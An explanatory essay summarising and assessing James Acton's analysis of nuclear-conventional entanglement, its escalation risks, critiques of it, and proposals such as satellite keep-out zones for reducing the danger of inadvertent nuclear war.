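# James Acton's recommendations for reducing entanglement risks and stabilizing nuclear deterrence

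## What is entanglement, and how does James Acton think it could start a nuclear war?

In nuclear strategy, entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their support systems interact so that action against one can threaten the other. For example, a radar that warns of nuclear missiles may also help its owner shoot down satellites. An enemy that bombs the radar to protect its satellites also makes it harder for the radar's owner to detect an incoming nuclear attack.

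James Acton, a physicist by training, co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He argues that entanglement could turn a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China into a nuclear war that neither side wanted. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume he edited, sets out Russian and Chinese views of the problem. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018), an article in the journal *International Security*, gives the fullest statement of his own argument. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) works out what governments might agree to do about the problem.

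Acton is concerned with inadvertent escalation, which occurs when one side acts deliberately without intending or expecting to escalate the war. It can happen without a malfunction or a rogue officer, for example when a commander orders a strike for a sound military reason and the enemy mistakes it for something worse.

### Four forms of entanglement

Much of the argument turns on command, control, communication and intelligence systems, or C3I: the satellites, radars, transmitters and networks with which a state detects attacks and directs its forces. In September 2018 Acton, Li and Zhao, in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, sorted the problem into four forms. (Li Bin and Tong Zhao are Chinese scholars who then worked with Acton at Carnegie.)

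- Non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces or the C3I behind them. Anti-satellite weapons, for instance, put early-warning satellites at risk.
- Some weapons are dual-use, which for a missile means that it can carry either kind of warhead. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in a single version that takes both.
- C3I can be dual-use as well, serving nuclear and non-nuclear operations at once. Russian radars watch for an incoming nuclear attack and also track objects in space.
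- Nuclear and non-nuclear equipment sometimes shares a site. Russia keeps its strategic bombers at the same bases as other aircraft.

Acton's own work concentrates on C3I. Many of these systems are in orbit or far from any likely battlefield, and he thinks analysts overlooked them for that reason. During the Cold War an attacker generally needed nuclear weapons to reach them, but now could use precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and perhaps malicious code. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) adds that the United States has come to rely more on dual-use systems while cutting the number of backups to save money. He also writes that the American, Russian and Chinese militaries all now plan for attacks on an enemy's C3I in a conventional war.

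Acton uses "incidental attack" to mean a non-nuclear strike on a dual-use C3I asset that is meant to win the conventional war but also degrades nuclear command. The consequences depend on who is attacked.

### Three routes to escalation

Crisis instability arises when a state that fears losing its nuclear forces comes under pressure to use them, or ready them for use, while it still can. China and Russia are at risk of this because both worry that the United States could destroy much of their arsenals, even with conventional weapons alone, and use missile defences to intercept whatever survived.

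If American forces bombed a Russian early-warning radar because it was helping Russia attack satellites, Russia might think the strike was the start of a campaign against its nuclear missiles. It could respond by sending mobile missiles out of their bases, putting bombers on alert or issuing nuclear threats, which the United States could then interpret as preparation to fire first. In the extreme case, Acton and colleagues write, Russia might launch a limited nuclear strike to terrify the United States into backing down. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. But if it dispersed its missiles only to protect them, the United States might still misread the move, because foreign officials trust that pledge much less than Chinese analysts do.

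Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that whether the United States could really disarm either country matters less than whether that country believes it might. Cyber operations make that belief easier to form. A state that finds foreign code in its command network may not have time to work out whether the code is there to spy or to sabotage. A state that doubts it would notice a skilful cyberattack could conclude that an attack might already be under way, even without any sign of one.

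The pressure on Beijing also depends on how it plans to retaliate. In 2019 Acton noted that China seemed to be considering launch under attack, firing nuclear missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Such a plan fails without warning sensors, so an American strike on Chinese sensors could make Beijing fear that it must use its missiles or lose them. China has since acquired much of the equipment needed for launch under attack. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power describes several large warning radars and a set of infrared satellites.

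The United States, by contrast, does not currently fear that anyone could disarm it. Acton's original contribution was to describe two ways a country with secure nuclear forces might still escalate.

In one scenario, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning," the United States suffers a non-nuclear strike on dual-use C3I, such as satellites and radars, and wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow. The mistake would be natural because a country planning a nuclear attack might well strike those same systems first.

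The other, the damage-limitation window, can arise even if Washington understands that the enemy is only trying to win a conventional battle. American strategy openly includes damage limitation, which means that if a war went nuclear, US forces would try to destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons before launch and intercept the rest in flight. That takes sophisticated C3I, for instance to find missiles that move around on trucks. If a conventional war were steadily wearing those systems down, American leaders might fear losing this option before the war turned nuclear. They would then have a reason to act early.

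Both mechanisms concern Washington because it has dual-use sensors and missile defences for its own territory, and has declared that it intends to limit damage. Analysts believe that Russian doctrine contains something similar to damage limitation, so the two countries differ only in degree.

### One attack, several readings

Acton's most frequent example is an attack on American early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches whatever the missiles carry. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) wrote that the United States would have only six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack once it had retired older systems, with a few ground-based radars as backup. In 2014, General William Shelton, then head of the US military's space command, said publicly that losing a single satellite could end continuous coverage of all potential launches.

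In a conventional war in Europe or East Asia, Russia or China might fire conventional ballistic missiles at regional targets and find that American defences were intercepting too many of them. The warning satellites cue those defences, so the attacker might disable one or more satellites, hoping to get its missiles through and stave off defeat. The strike would almost certainly kill nobody, and the attacker would see it as a limited measure against a military system that was harming it.

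For officials in Washington, the loss of these satellites is more ambiguous. The same satellites would detect missiles heading for American cities, and they supply data to the defences that protect the United States itself against a small nuclear attack. Their loss is as consistent with an enemy clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on the American homeland as it is with the regional explanation, and analysts cannot tell from the damage which is right. Even officials who guess correctly still have to report that the country has lost part of what it would need for damage limitation.

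In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, an International Security policy brief drawn from his article, Acton says a president would then be more likely to take a lesser step than to use nuclear weapons. The United States could threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued, a possibility its 2018 nuclear policy had already raised. Or it could bomb the anti-satellite weapons to protect its remaining satellites. This would be a major escalation if those weapons were deep inside Russia or China and American forces had so far avoided such targets to contain the war.

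Crisis instability can then arise on the Chinese side too. China used a modified DF-21 ballistic missile to attack a satellite in 2007, and the DF-21 family also has a nuclear role. If the United States hunted for anti-satellite launchers, China could therefore think it was hunting for nuclear missiles. China might respond by dispersing its forces, and the United States might misread that move. If a country did use nuclear weapons, Acton expects it would more likely launch a limited strike to frighten its opponent than try to disarm it.

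### How good is the case?

In the 2018 article, Acton argues that China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems in a conventional war, and that even a few physical strikes could impair the American ability to monitor nuclear launches. He can point to the small number of satellites and Shelton's admission as evidence of this vulnerability. On intentions, he cites Chinese strategists who specifically advocate attacking such satellites in a conventional conflict, and Russian work on ground-based lasers to target them.

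Acton's argument is based on an analysis of military systems and doctrine. It is quite persuasive about what each side could do and why it might want to, but much weaker about how leaders would react, because there has been no wartime case of nuclear use, or even a near miss, that could be used to test the mechanism he describes.

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, criticize that gap most forcefully. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), they argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A leader who fears for his arsenal can surrender, negotiate, hit back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or put nuclear forces on alert. Starting a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is almost always worse than any of these, because it invites the attack the leader hopes to avoid.

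Kroenig and Massa's false-dilemma objection is strong against the idea of a sudden jump to nuclear war, but weaker against Acton's own account. Their list of safer alternatives includes nuclear alerts and veiled nuclear threats, which are also the intermediate steps through which he expects a crisis to worsen. The two sides disagree about whether such steps would calm or alarm the opponent, and logic alone cannot settle that. The objection also does not address misinterpreted warning, in which Washington responds to an attack it thinks is coming, without fearing the loss of its arsenal.

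Kroenig and Massa also doubt that there would be time for a nuclear response. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and first detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in about six minutes, too soon for a government to identify it, consult leaders and launch a nuclear strike. This weakens the fear that one ambiguous aircraft could set off a nuclear war, but it doesn't apply to an attack on satellites, whose effects on a government's thinking could build up over hours or days.

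Their historical cases have the same limitation. Soviet fighters shot down American bombers of nuclear-capable types during the Korean War. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. None of these episodes led to nuclear use, which is decent evidence that leaders do not panic when they face dual-use weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear arms, and Kroenig and Massa concede that there is no comparable historical case of a blinding attack on a nuclear state's command and control, so Acton's central scenario remains untested.

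Another counterargument is that the danger of attacking dual-use systems will deter sensible enemies from doing so, and entanglement will therefore keep the peace. This works only if the enemy believes in the danger, and Acton and colleagues report that few people in Russia or China regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They add that this disbelief makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who think it unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst about ambiguous events in war.

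The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang raises a more troubling doubt, because he is a specialist who once thought otherwise. In 2016 he wrote that China's leaders would face strong use-it-or-lose-it pressure. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) examined that pressure, unauthorised or accidental launch, and damage limitation, based on how well China's nuclear forces would survive an attack and how China commands them. He judged the risk that a major conventional war would escalate inadvertently to be "extremely low", provided both sides take precautions and restrain themselves in their planning and operations. Acton recommends something close to this, so Wu's finding casts more doubt on Acton's warning than on his recommendations.

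Another objection is that damage limitation would not work against Russia or China, so there is no window to close. In a preface he added to his article after publication, Acton agrees that the United States could not deprive either country of its ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. But he says Washington plans for damage limitation anyway, and political leaders may not grasp how badly the plan would probably fail. They might therefore hesitate to give it up in a large war. This answer is coherent, but it makes the mechanism depend on leaders being poorly informed about their own forces.

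Technology may also make C3I less fragile than the argument assumes. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect that large constellations in low orbit could replace the few warning and communication satellites that now sit far above the equator. They estimate that a SpaceX Starlink communication satellite costs about $250,000, compared with several hundred million dollars for a typical commercial communication satellite around 1990. An enemy has less reason to attack if it must destroy hundreds of cheap satellites to gain anything, and the defender loses little with each satellite destroyed.

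Nobody has a reliable figure for the danger. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports an expert forecast that put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent. The forecast covers every cause, not just entanglement, and the factor that changed it most was the stationing of American nuclear weapons in the region, which raised it to 3.4 percent. Acton's mechanisms can account for only part of this small probability, but a nuclear exchange would be catastrophic.

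If the diagnosis is even partly right, a remedy has to make attacks on these systems rarer, less damaging or harder to misread. In a 2018 talk summarised in SMA's *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton warned that making attacks less likely often conflicts with making them less consequential. An enemy fighting a conventional war would have no reason to attack a satellite that serves only nuclear forces, but if someone did attack it, Washington would have good reason to expect nuclear war. Better understanding between governments can correct a misinterpreted warning, but it cannot reopen a damage-limitation window, because in that case Washington may have understood the attack correctly. Only fewer attacks, sturdier systems or a change in American strategy would help with that problem.

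## What does Acton think each government should do on its own?

In his closing chapter of *Entanglement*, Acton called unilateral action the most realistic option, at least at first. In 2018, he and colleagues saw it as the only realistic approach because U.S. relations with both Russia and China were so poor. A year later, Acton thought that even starting serious talks about the risks would be a major breakthrough.

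Acton recommends unilateral steps not only because relations are bad but also because much of the danger depends on things each government controls itself, including which weapons it buys, how it plans to use them, and whether its leaders understand how their actions look to an enemy. A government can also change its war plans in secret without conceding anything. Acton says governments have nothing to lose from such a process, which is true of studying the problem but less true of acting on the results, since sparing a useful target is a disadvantage in battle. He asks only that planners weigh escalation risk, not that it always override military need. He and his co-authors Li and Zhao also advised against waiting for relations to improve, because armed forces that have already absorbed new weapons will resist limits on them more strongly.

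### Awareness

The simplest step is to teach civilian and military leaders that each side can misread attacks on dual-use systems. A president who knows this has a reason to pause before treating the loss of a warning satellite as the prelude to a nuclear attack, and a commander has a reason to choose a target other than a dual-use system or write a plan that doesn't require attacking one. Acton, Li and Zhao proposed that each country also weigh the risks of entanglement against its benefits, probably in a classified study.

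In 2019 Acton suggested making one senior official, such as the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, responsible for raising awareness and making sure that every relevant military activity took escalation into account. He explained why such an official was needed in *Is It a Nuke?*, a 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment. Risk reduction often has supporters in the Pentagon, some of them senior, but they have much less influence than the people who buy weapons or write contingency plans. The State Department cares more about the subject but has little power to change American forces or plans.

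Congress has already tried something close to this. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020, it asked that same under secretary to report on how the department ensured that its decisions took account of inadvertent escalation. The Pentagon titled its response "Managing Risks of Nuclear Escalation". In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Panda and Acton write that the omission of the word "inadvertent" was probably deliberate. The response discussed the risk that enemies might underestimate American resolve, but ignored the possibility that they might overestimate the ambition of American war aims.

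So giving an official the job is not enough if that official can answer a different question from the one Congress asked. Panda and Acton did find it encouraging that in 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time in its annual report on Chinese military power that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could inadvertently degrade its nuclear command and create pressure to use nuclear weapons or lose them. Some people in the department evidently understood the problem, though the report was not the place for advice on war plans.

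### War plans and purchases

Acton wants the people who choose targets to think this way too. In an interview for the podcast *Press the Button*, which Zack Brown wrote up in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he said the most fundamental step is for somebody to tell decision-makers that an operation has military advantages but also big risks. War plans are secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening.

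His most concrete example is the Baltic. In 2019 NATO kept few forces in and around the Baltic states and relied on rapid reinforcement to defend them. Acton argued that the United States would probably have to buy time for the reinforcements by launching conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including on C3I. Stationing more troops there in advance would reduce the need for those strikes and might also reduce US reliance on nuclear weapons. This is a much bigger decision than training generals, because it costs money and would increase peacetime friction to make a war less dangerous. Acton admits that Russia would find a larger force provocative.

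When buying a new weapon, a planner who considered only its range and price would miss that it can turn a harmless enemy system into a target. For example, ground-based early-warning radars would barely detect a boost-glide missile, so satellites would be the best way to detect its launch. Acton pointed out that Russian and Chinese warning satellites may have had no role in conventional war so far. If the United States deployed conventional boost-glide missiles, those satellites would gain such a role, giving American commanders a reason to attack them.

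### Missiles that can carry either warhead

In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton argued that ambiguity about a missile's warhead is probably more dangerous before launch than after. American intelligence might mistake conventional Chinese missiles for nuclear ones and conclude that Beijing had escalated. Or American forces might destroy nuclear missiles that they believed were conventional.

Ideally, states would reconsider whether they want such weapons at all. Acton does not expect them to, partly because developing one missile for both jobs is much cheaper than developing two. His advice to Washington is more modest:

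- Before the Pentagon buys a new category of ambiguous weapon, a civilian-led team should assess the escalation risk and report to the Under Secretary for Policy. He wanted the first assessment to cover the planned nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. The missile itself might not be dual-use, but it would almost certainly go on submarines or ships that until then had carried only conventional weapons.
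- Decision-makers should see a similar assessment before they authorize strikes with or against ambiguous weapons. If the target is ambiguous, intelligence analysts should state how confident they are about its warhead.
- If the United States uses dual-use aircraft to send a nuclear signal, it should keep some of them out of the conventional war, or say explicitly which units are carrying nuclear weapons.
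- If no American aircraft are carrying nuclear weapons, Washington should say so, and keep saying so until that changes.

The last suggestion is easy to carry out, but an enemy has little reason to trust a promise made in the middle of a war. And if Washington stopped repeating the assurance, the enemy would have reason to think that crews had started loading the bombs. That would help a president who wanted to send a signal but hurt one who wanted to prepare quietly. The assessments are a better idea because they don't require the enemy to believe anything.

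Acton also argues that officials could not handle all this once a crisis began. If a country misidentifies its enemy's missiles, neither side will know about the mistake, so neither will try to correct it.

### Satellites that can survive losses

In 2018 Acton proposed replacing America's few large warning satellites with many small infrared sensors, perhaps 20 or 30, carried on military and civilian satellites launched for other purposes. The United States had used a similar system, AFSATCOM, for communications during the Cold War. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but the network could lose several and keep working. Acton hoped the savings might also pay for a few dedicated satellites, but he preferred the small sensors if the country had to choose.

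This would entangle more systems. An enemy might attack a host satellite for unrelated reasons and destroy its warning sensor. But Acton's idea works because losing any one sensor would matter little, so Washington would have less reason to panic and the enemy would have less to gain.

The United States has since moved part of the way. General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, had called the existing warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017. The Pentagon now plans to spread warning sensors across several orbits, as Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, describe. In July 2024 the main plans were:

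| Orbit | Satellites | Schedule or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary | 2, down from a planned 3 | $7.8 billion, including ground systems |
| Polar | 2 | First launch in 2028 |
| Medium | 6 past their main design review | First launch by late 2026 |
| Low, first batch | 28 | Launches from late 2024 |
| Low, second batch | Near-global coverage | First launch in April 2027 |

Unlike Acton's sensors, most of these will have their own satellites, and the Pentagon is keeping a few large satellites. But the principle of spreading systems across many satellites is the same. According to Hays and Mineiro, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400.

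Whether this lowers the risk depends on how the enemy attacks. It should help a good deal against missiles or lasers that disable satellites one at a time. But the first low-orbit batch is meant to help US forces in the Pacific watch Chinese and North Korean launches, and some later satellites will carry sensors precise enough to guide interceptors. China would therefore have even more reason to attack them in a conventional war. It might look for ways to disable many at once, for instance by attacking the ground stations, which Acton expects hypersonic weapons to threaten.

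The worst case is a nuclear explosion in low orbit. Hays and Mineiro write that a single one would not directly kill anyone but could cause most satellites there to fail within weeks or months, unless they were hardened against radiation. They want the United States to harden the low-orbit satellites that support nuclear command. In a shorter version for the Atlantic Council, they add that the Pentagon should not rely on low-orbit networks for that mission if it cannot protect them at an acceptable cost. They also doubt that three agencies can combine their sensors into a system reliable enough for nuclear warning. If they are right, the new network could survive more attacks but be harder to trust.

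Communication satellites have gone in the opposite direction, towards separation. The current ones, called AEHF, serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In *Reversal of Nuclear-Conventional Entanglement in Outer Space* (2023), Wilson and Rumbaugh trace a series of Air Force decisions between 2017 and 2019 to build separate strategic and tactical satellites. They attribute these decisions more to procurement reform and bureaucratic politics than to any strategy for reducing escalation. In May 2024 the Space Force asked for proposals to build four new strategic satellites, a programme worth about $8 billion. These are to supplement AEHF and then replace it in the 2030s, so the two missions will share satellites for some years.

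Analysts disagree about whether separation is safer. Wilson and Rumbaugh cite a 2021 study by Harrison, Johnson and Young of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which sets out both sides. An enemy that wanted to avoid nuclear war could attack the tactical satellites and leave the strategic ones alone. But the lower risk of nuclear war might make it more willing to attack the tactical satellites. It might also be unable to tell the two kinds apart, or might not believe what the US government said about them.

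In 2018, Acton was sceptical of separating nuclear from conventional systems, partly because he thought two complete command systems would cost too much. He saw a more fundamental problem with separating warning systems, since no sensor could be purely nuclear or purely conventional if an incoming missile could carry either warhead. That objection does not apply to communications, because the sender knows which forces a message is for, so the American choice on communications is more defensible than his general argument suggests.

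In July 2026, Acton and Panda (2026) still judged in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that new technology might threaten American command systems even more than it threatens the nuclear forces themselves.

### Nuclear threats to protect command systems

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, the Trump administration tried to deter non-nuclear attacks on US nuclear command or warning systems by saying that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response. As far as Acton knew, Washington had never made this threat explicitly before.

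Acton thought it was a mistake for the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation for attacks on satellites. Disabling a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, while a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions of people. Russia and China might well conclude that no president would carry out the threat, and attack anyway. The president would then have to choose between nuclear retaliation and backing down, which would cast doubt on every other American nuclear threat.

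Acton concedes that the threat would have some logic if these systems served only nuclear forces. Hays and Mineiro offer a better argument for it, though they do not discuss the 2018 wording. They write that senior American decision-makers regard deliberate attacks on nuclear command as crossing a red line, which could trigger nuclear war. Washington developed a shared understanding of this with Moscow during the Cold War but has none with Beijing, and Chinese leaders may even see value in the uncertainty. If an American president might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons, it is dangerous for China not to know.

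Acton partly agrees. In 2019 he wrote that public statements could help warn enemies about the risks of attacking dual-use systems, but that less bellicose language might work better. A warning that such attacks could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war would make the risk clear to Beijing without committing the president to anything.

Current policy is vaguer. According to Acton and Panda, the most recent posture review, from 2022, says that nuclear weapons deter "strategic attacks", which include any nuclear use and "other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Acton and Panda call this definition circular. It could cover the loss of warning satellites if a president decided that vital interests were at stake. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that the administration's January 2026 National Defense Strategy emphasizes a role for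 nuclear weapons in managing escalation. That suggests Washington is still willing to make such threats.

American war plans also still provide for damage limitation, including the option of striking first at an enemy's nuclear forces, command systems and leaders. The United States could give up that option without any other government's agreement, and doing so would remove the fear that the damage-limitation window is closing. But Washington and some of its allies believe that the option makes American promises to defend allies more credible. Acton (2025) has urged the United States to design its nuclear strategy to maximize deterrence while reducing the risks of escalation, arms racing and proliferation.

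### Why governments resist

China may not want to disentangle its forces. If American commanders cannot tell which Chinese missiles are nuclear, they may hesitate to attack any of them, so the nuclear missiles protect the conventional ones. In 2020 Acton thought China was more likely than Russia or the United States to be exploiting this already, though he found the evidence far from conclusive. Separation would also be organizationally difficult for the Chinese Rocket Force, which operates both kinds. The main barrier for Russia is money.

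Acton thinks planners everywhere, not only in Russia and China, also tend to discount the danger of inadvertent escalation because it has never led to nuclear use, because people tend to treat small probabilities as zero, and because nobody can put a credible price on nuclear war in a procurement budget. Blame is another obstacle. Many Chinese experts say that the United States created the problem and should fix it, while some American officials say that China chose to run nuclear and conventional operations through the same systems and must accept the consequences.

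Some remedies, such as Chinese early warning, create new dangers. If China could launch under attack, its leaders would have less reason to fear a disarming strike and should be calmer in a crisis. But they might then have only minutes to act on sensor data, and a false alarm could lead them to start a nuclear war.

Boost-glide missiles make this worse. In *Entanglement*, Acton's Russian co-authors warned that ground radars would detect them too late, so Moscow would have to decide from satellite data alone whether to launch. Acton expects China to face the same problem if it adopts launch under attack. In 2019 he thought China was more likely to do so temporarily, during a crisis, than to keep its forces on alert every day. That would reduce the number of days on which a false alarm could start a war, but Chinese leaders would be most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis.

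## How would Acton keep warning and command systems from being attacked?

A government can build sturdier satellites on its own, but it needs a rival's cooperation to keep the rival's spacecraft away from them. Since 2018, Acton has proposed several kinds of mutual restraint. His proposals for space have narrowed from a ban on a class of weapons to a rule about how far spacecraft must stay from a rival's satellites.

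### From banning weapons to limiting tests

Acton made his earliest proposal with Li and Zhao in 2018. They suggested that the United States and Russia consider a ban on testing and deploying weapons designed specifically to attack satellites. The ban would not have covered missile-defence interceptors, which can also hit satellites, but they thought it would still help because the dedicated weapons may pose a much greater threat to the most important nuclear C3I satellites, most of which are high above the equator. For the United States and China, which had less experience of working together, they raised the possibility of a joint statement recognizing the risks of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear C3I.

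Washington had tried something similar before. President Jimmy Carter wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev about Soviet anti-satellite tests in November 1977, but no treaty followed, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space*. One lasting difficulty is deciding what counts as a weapon. In 2022 China's SJ-21 satellite performed a useful service by towing a dead navigation satellite out of the way, but it could presumably tow away a working satellite too. Project Ploughshares' *Crafting new solutions to avert an arms race in outer space* reports a related objection from Western governments, that the draft space-weapons treaty promoted by Russia and China does not define the weapons it would ban or explain how to verify the ban.

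In 2019 Acton proposed an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above an unspecified altitude, and a norm against any cyber interference with C3I. He expected both to be very hard to define and carry out. A test ban would not require counting weapons in storage or in orbit, but a state could still practise most of an attack by flying one satellite close to another without destroying either.

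### Keep-out zones

The 2021 proposal, which Acton wrote with MacDonald and Vaddi, would regulate how close satellites may come to each other, which avoids the need to define a weapon. It covers geostationary orbit and the elongated Molniya orbits, in which satellites linger over the Northern Hemisphere at almost 40,000 kilometres. American warning satellites use both, and Russian ones use Molniya orbits.

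Acton and colleagues expect ground-based lasers to remain too weak to damage satellites at these heights for the foreseeable future. A missile fired from the ground takes hours to reach that altitude, so the target might have time to move. Acton and colleagues worry more about co-orbital weapons, which a state places in orbit in advance and can later send to ram a satellite or attack it from nearby.

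Under their plan China, Russia and the United States would make a politically binding promise with these rules:

- Each protected satellite would have a keep-out zone with a radius of 700 kilometres. The other two states would promise not to manoeuvre their satellites into it.
- A state could cross a zone to reposition a satellite if it gave at least 24 hours' notice before reaching the edge. The satellite would have to stay at least 250 kilometres from the protected one and spend as little time in the zone as possible.
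- No state could have more than one satellite at a time inside another participant's zones.
- Only state-owned satellites on confidential lists, exchanged every year, would have zones. States could add or remove satellites at any time. All their other state-owned satellites would still have to respect the zones.
- If two satellites in different Molniya orbits were going to pass within 700 kilometres of each other, neither owner would have to move, but each would warn the other 24 hours ahead.
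- The three states would meet once a year to discuss compliance and would raise urgent complaints through diplomats.

The most immediate benefit of the zones would be fewer false alarms. States routinely reposition satellites, and during a war the owner of a warning satellite could mistake an innocent move for the start of an attack. The rules would still apply in wartime, and a state that didn't intend to attack would have good reason to obey them. An attacker would also have to start from farther away, giving the satellite's owner more time to notice and move it. Negotiating the zones would let each government explain how dangerous an attack on its high-altitude satellites would be. Acton and colleagues admit that the zones could not physically stop a state that had decided to attack.

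Acton and MacDonald took the idea to a wider audience in December 2021, soon after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. In Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, they pointed out that most nuclear command satellites orbit far above the resulting debris but are increasingly vulnerable to co-orbital weapons. They called for zones of 430 miles (the same 700 kilometres) and 24 hours' notice of repositioning. They wanted talks to start immediately because governments would find it almost impossible to negotiate zones during a war.

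### How much warning would a zone give?

In chapter 6 of their report, Acton and colleagues estimate that a satellite would take about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to its centre on a fuel-efficient path, or six hours if it used as much fuel as a communication satellite uses in a year to hold its position. But in Appendix B, which deals with fast chases, they say the same amount of fuel would allow a crossing in two to three hours. They do not explain the difference, and the two figures cannot both be right.

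By a rough calculation, the two-hour crossing time fits the amount of fuel given in Appendix B, while the six-hour figure implies a much smaller yearly allowance. Engineers express fuel as the change in speed it can produce, and the appendix puts a year of position-holding at about 0.2 kilometres per second. Covering the 720 kilometres in its example, or one degree of geostationary orbit, in two hours means approaching the target at an average of 0.1 kilometres per second. The attacker has to gain that speed and then lose it, which takes a total of 0.2 kilometres per second. A six-hour crossing takes only about 0.07, or a third as much.

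An attacking satellite would probably have enough fuel for the faster crossing, since medium and large satellites typically start out with enough for a total change in velocity of 1 to 4 kilometres per second. A satellite meant only to ram its target would not need to brake, so it could arrive in about an hour using the same 0.2 kilometres per second.

The zones work only if somebody is watching. Acton and colleagues suggest that each state would ideally observe the space around its satellites every two or three hours. Between observations, a weapon that takes six hours to cross a zone could cover only a third or half of the distance, but one that takes only two or three hours could cover all of it.

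In practice, states might not manage to look even that often:

- Ordinary telescopes on the ground cannot see satellites in daylight, which lasts twelve hours a day on average, or through cloud.
- Infrared telescopes can work in daylight, but probably not when the satellite appears too close to the sun.
- Optical sensors in low orbit have the same trouble with the sun. Canada's NEOSSat cannot observe a given geostationary satellite for six hours each day.
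- Radars work at any hour and in any weather, but they see only a tiny patch of sky at a time. The three American radars that Acton and colleagues list seem to leave a gap between 70 and 110 degrees east, roughly from India to Vietnam. About 30 of the 100 or so Chinese, Russian and American geostationary satellites were in that gap.

Acton and colleagues concede that an aggressor could attack during such a gap without being detected. They think the United States could probably verify the agreement for most of geostationary orbit, but they are less sure that Russia could, and least sure about China. They expect both countries to get better at tracking satellites, because a state needs to do so both to protect its own and to attack someone else's.

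Larger zones would give more warning, because doubling the distance would roughly double the crossing time for a given amount of fuel. As of January 2021, the three states would have had to move seven geostationary satellites to create one-degree zones and 15 to create two-degree zones. Acton and colleagues chose 700 kilometres, or about one degree, as a compromise between warning and disruption. But they describe repositioning as routine, so doubling the warning seems worth moving eight more satellites, at least on the 2021 numbers.

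### Would the three governments want zones?

The main political obstacle, according to Acton and colleagues, is that China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites in high orbits, and the United States may want the same ability against theirs. The American military depends more on satellites, so China and Russia have more to gain from attacking them.

Robert Farley, who teaches at the University of Kentucky, raised a similar objection in 19FortyFive when discussing the Defense One article. Satellites help armies find and hit targets, and he thought it was a lot to ask commanders to treat such important infrastructure as off limits. He described Acton and MacDonald as proposing a ban on attacking nuclear satellites that would also require states to separate their nuclear and conventional networks, although they had proposed neither. His doubt about commanders still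 applies to keep-out zones, because a commander who hopes to attack a satellite will not want to give up a good starting position.

Acton and colleagues had already partly answered this in their report by noting that China and Russia increasingly rely on satellites themselves. Russia was rebuilding its space-based warning system, and China was developing its first. A state that might launch under attack should want satellites to confirm what its radars detect, and so should want those satellites to be safe.

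Developments since then support this argument better for China than for Russia. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), China has more than 510 satellites that can gather intelligence, while Russia made only 17 launches in 2025, down from an earlier average of at least 26. But China is putting its new communication constellations in low orbit, where the zones would not apply. A country that relies more on its satellites also has more to lose from a war in space, but its enemy has more reason to start one.

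The plan also leaves out private satellites and those of other countries, partly to avoid breaking the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory in space. A company's satellite would have no zone and would not have to respect anyone else's. Acton and colleagues expect some disputes about who owns a satellite and would leave them to the annual meeting or diplomats. Such disputes could become more serious as companies learn to handle other spacecraft. In March 2026, a Chinese company launched a servicing satellite with a robotic arm, although only into low orbit.

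### Closer approaches and few talks

Since 2021 the three countries have regularly made the kind of close approaches that the zones would forbid. In June 2025 two Chinese satellites twice came within docking range of each other in geostationary orbit, apparently to test refuelling. Defense-Aerospace's *Chinese Shijian-25 and -21 Satellites Execute Close GEO Rendezvous for Refueling Test* (2025) described American surveillance satellites watching from either side. American inspector satellites routinely fly within a few dozen miles of Chinese and Russian satellites to photograph them, according to Ars Technica's *Three's a party* (2026).

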